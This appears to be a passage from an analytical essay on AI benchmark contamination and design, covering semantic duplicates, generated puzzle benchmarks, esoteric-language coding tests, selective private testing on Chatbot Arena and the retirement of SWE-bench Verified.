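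It is less clear that the new skill was narrow. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of mysteries on which Olmo did little better than guessing, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark, HumanEval, by 12 points, which looks more like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, they had almost no effect.

The researchers also tested a duplication rate they consider realistic, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out items than versions trained without the duplicates. However, the rate of four per 10,000 comes from MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows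 what would happen if MuSR stories were as common in training data as those exercises.

So secrecy can fail even without a leak, at least for MuSR, and the usual filters miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. That benchmark would serve the same purpose as the human-designed levels that Justesen and colleagues used to test agents trained on generated levels.

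### Problems computed on demand

BeyondBench generates its questions instead of using a fixed list. It covers 44 types of problem, from adding up a list to Sudoku, and the user sets the size. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a conventional solver first looks for every valid answer. The software skips problems that have none and accepts any valid answer to the rest. This improves on an answer key with a single entry, and it doesn't need a person or another language model to mark answers.

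Generators also make it easy to see how performance changes with puzzle size. Srivastava and colleagues report that models solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudokus but under 10% of 9×9 ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, most open-source models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. They take these sharp drops as a sign that models can't keep track of a long procedure.

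Part of the sudden drop in accuracy comes from measuring puzzle size by the number of disks. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A model that gets 98% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 87% of three-disk puzzles, 53% with five disks, 28% with six and under 1% with eight. A constant error rate can therefore produce a steep fall, though not quite as sudden as the one reported. Larger problems also aren't always harder. In puzzles where letters stand for digits, one model's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

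GPT-5, using tools, got the best score on the hard problems, 71.7%. Stronger models have come out since, but a user can respond by making the problems larger.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is negligible because each type has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. That count can't be right for the small sizes. There are only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids, so emptying cells in every possible way gives at most 288 × 2¹⁶, or about 19 million, puzzles. The count for the Tower of Hanoi includes problems that differ only in the letters used for the pegs. The researchers also used seed 42 in all their experiments, and the generator is a public package, so a developer could probably reproduce the published test. The Mario organisers avoided this by using seeds that entrants didn't know.

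A generator with a secret seed and large problems protects against memorised answers, but a developer can still train on other problems from the same generator. Developers already train on generators like these, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) offers a collection of them for training. Training on its mathematical problems raised one small model's score by 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems written by people, but by only about half a point on GSM8k. *Reasoning Core* (2026) also reports that training on generated problems can improve scores on outside reasoning tests, though by varying amounts and not in every setting.

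Srivastava and colleagues say that their benchmark should reward learning a general method from similar problems. As with the racing drivers, whether it should depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that had practised on a million Sudokus would be good at Sudoku, but its score would be little evidence of how well it reasons in general. The team tested 101 existing models, so they did not measure how much such practice would raise a model's score on BeyondBench.

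An evaluator could measure how well a model's skill carries over to new types of problem by hiding whole types, as the Procgen organisers hid whole games. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this design, training on 13 types from Reasoning Gym and testing on both those and ten others. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the skill is specific to the training types, although all 23 types come from one collection.

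### Ordinary problems in strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 ordinary programming exercises, the easiest of which is adding two numbers, in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, a program in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

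The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python or JavaScript. In the strange languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and several attempts with error messages in between. Sharma and Chopra concluded that models could not transfer their programming skill to languages outside their training data. Coding agents seemed to do only slightly better, and the highest score in any of the languages on the *EsoLang-Bench* website was 13.8%, on Brainfuck.

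That conclusion held for a few months at most. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six agents a workspace where they could save files and run code, with no limit on the number of runs. The study left out one language, Unlambda, because its programs took too long to run.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Average of four languages | SWE-bench Verified |
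|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

GPT-5.4 had also taken the first test, where it solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck exercises from the documentation alone, so its improvement came from the harness rather than new training data. The two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, then ran that code and fixed the Python if it failed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, the number of exercises solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

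Describing the trick to weaker agents didn't help them much. Giving them a small library of Python code for producing Brainfuck, without any solutions, raised the number of exercises Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, but Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7.

An agent could hardly have got these scores by remembering Brainfuck programs, so the strange languages worked in that respect. But agents could still use familiar skills, and the low scores of the first version understated what the models could do. A sensible programmer would also write a translator, so it would be odd to call it cheating.

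Sharma and Chopra think that companies won't train on these languages because doing so would be "economically irrational". That is true only as long as companies don't care about their scores on the benchmark. A company could now have an agent write thousands of Brainfuck programs to train on, much as developers could generate ARC-AGI puzzles. It is unknown whether the test would still be useful after that.

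### Many private entries, one public score

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score similar to a chess rating. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead about 52%. Users keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test to memorise.

The Arena's weak point was that companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor that had complained to the Arena about how its models were treated.

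The top score among many private versions of a model is likely to be partly luck, as it is among 100 equal contest entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of the effect, with a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this arbitrarily. The operators estimate that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

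Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is within the margin of error, but picking the best score takes advantage of that error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Luck alone would therefore add something like 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several rivals but much less than 100.

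Real versions also differ, and the company may be picking one that voters truly prefer. New votes won't remove that advantage, because it isn't luck. It can still mislead people if the version suits Arena voters better than other users, or if the company releases a different one. The operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer.

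Companies can also learn from the questions that Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions with answers graded by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard isn't the Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena-style questions.

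LMArena says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. Willison thought LMArena's first reply skipped the main point, that companies could quietly drop their worse results. In a longer response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes should correct for luck, as a final on fresh games does, but they do nothing about fitting to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues want every score published, including those of failed versions, and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

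### Replacing a worn-out test

The six coding agents whose results differed so much in Brainfuck scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and its fix must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after engineers had checked it for errors, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

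OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

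The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks each model could recall. But a model that has memorized the repair can supply the unstated name that an unfair test requires, so higher scores near the top of the scale may have come largely from memorization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark as flawed.

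OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from other projects. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15–24% unsolvable. If OpenAI's figure is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes, while others require a lucky guess or knowledge of the original code.

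OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI was justified in retiring the earlier test, but the replacement was also built from old public code and largely repeated the problem of unfair tasks, even though OpenAI had found less contamination in it.

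OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, takes this approach. Its tasks concern real projects, but people wrote the problems and tests from scratch, so there was no published fix for a model to have memorized. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%. The wide spread is encouraging, but SWE-bench Pro also looked hard at first, and only a task-by-task audit showed how much of its difficulty was real.
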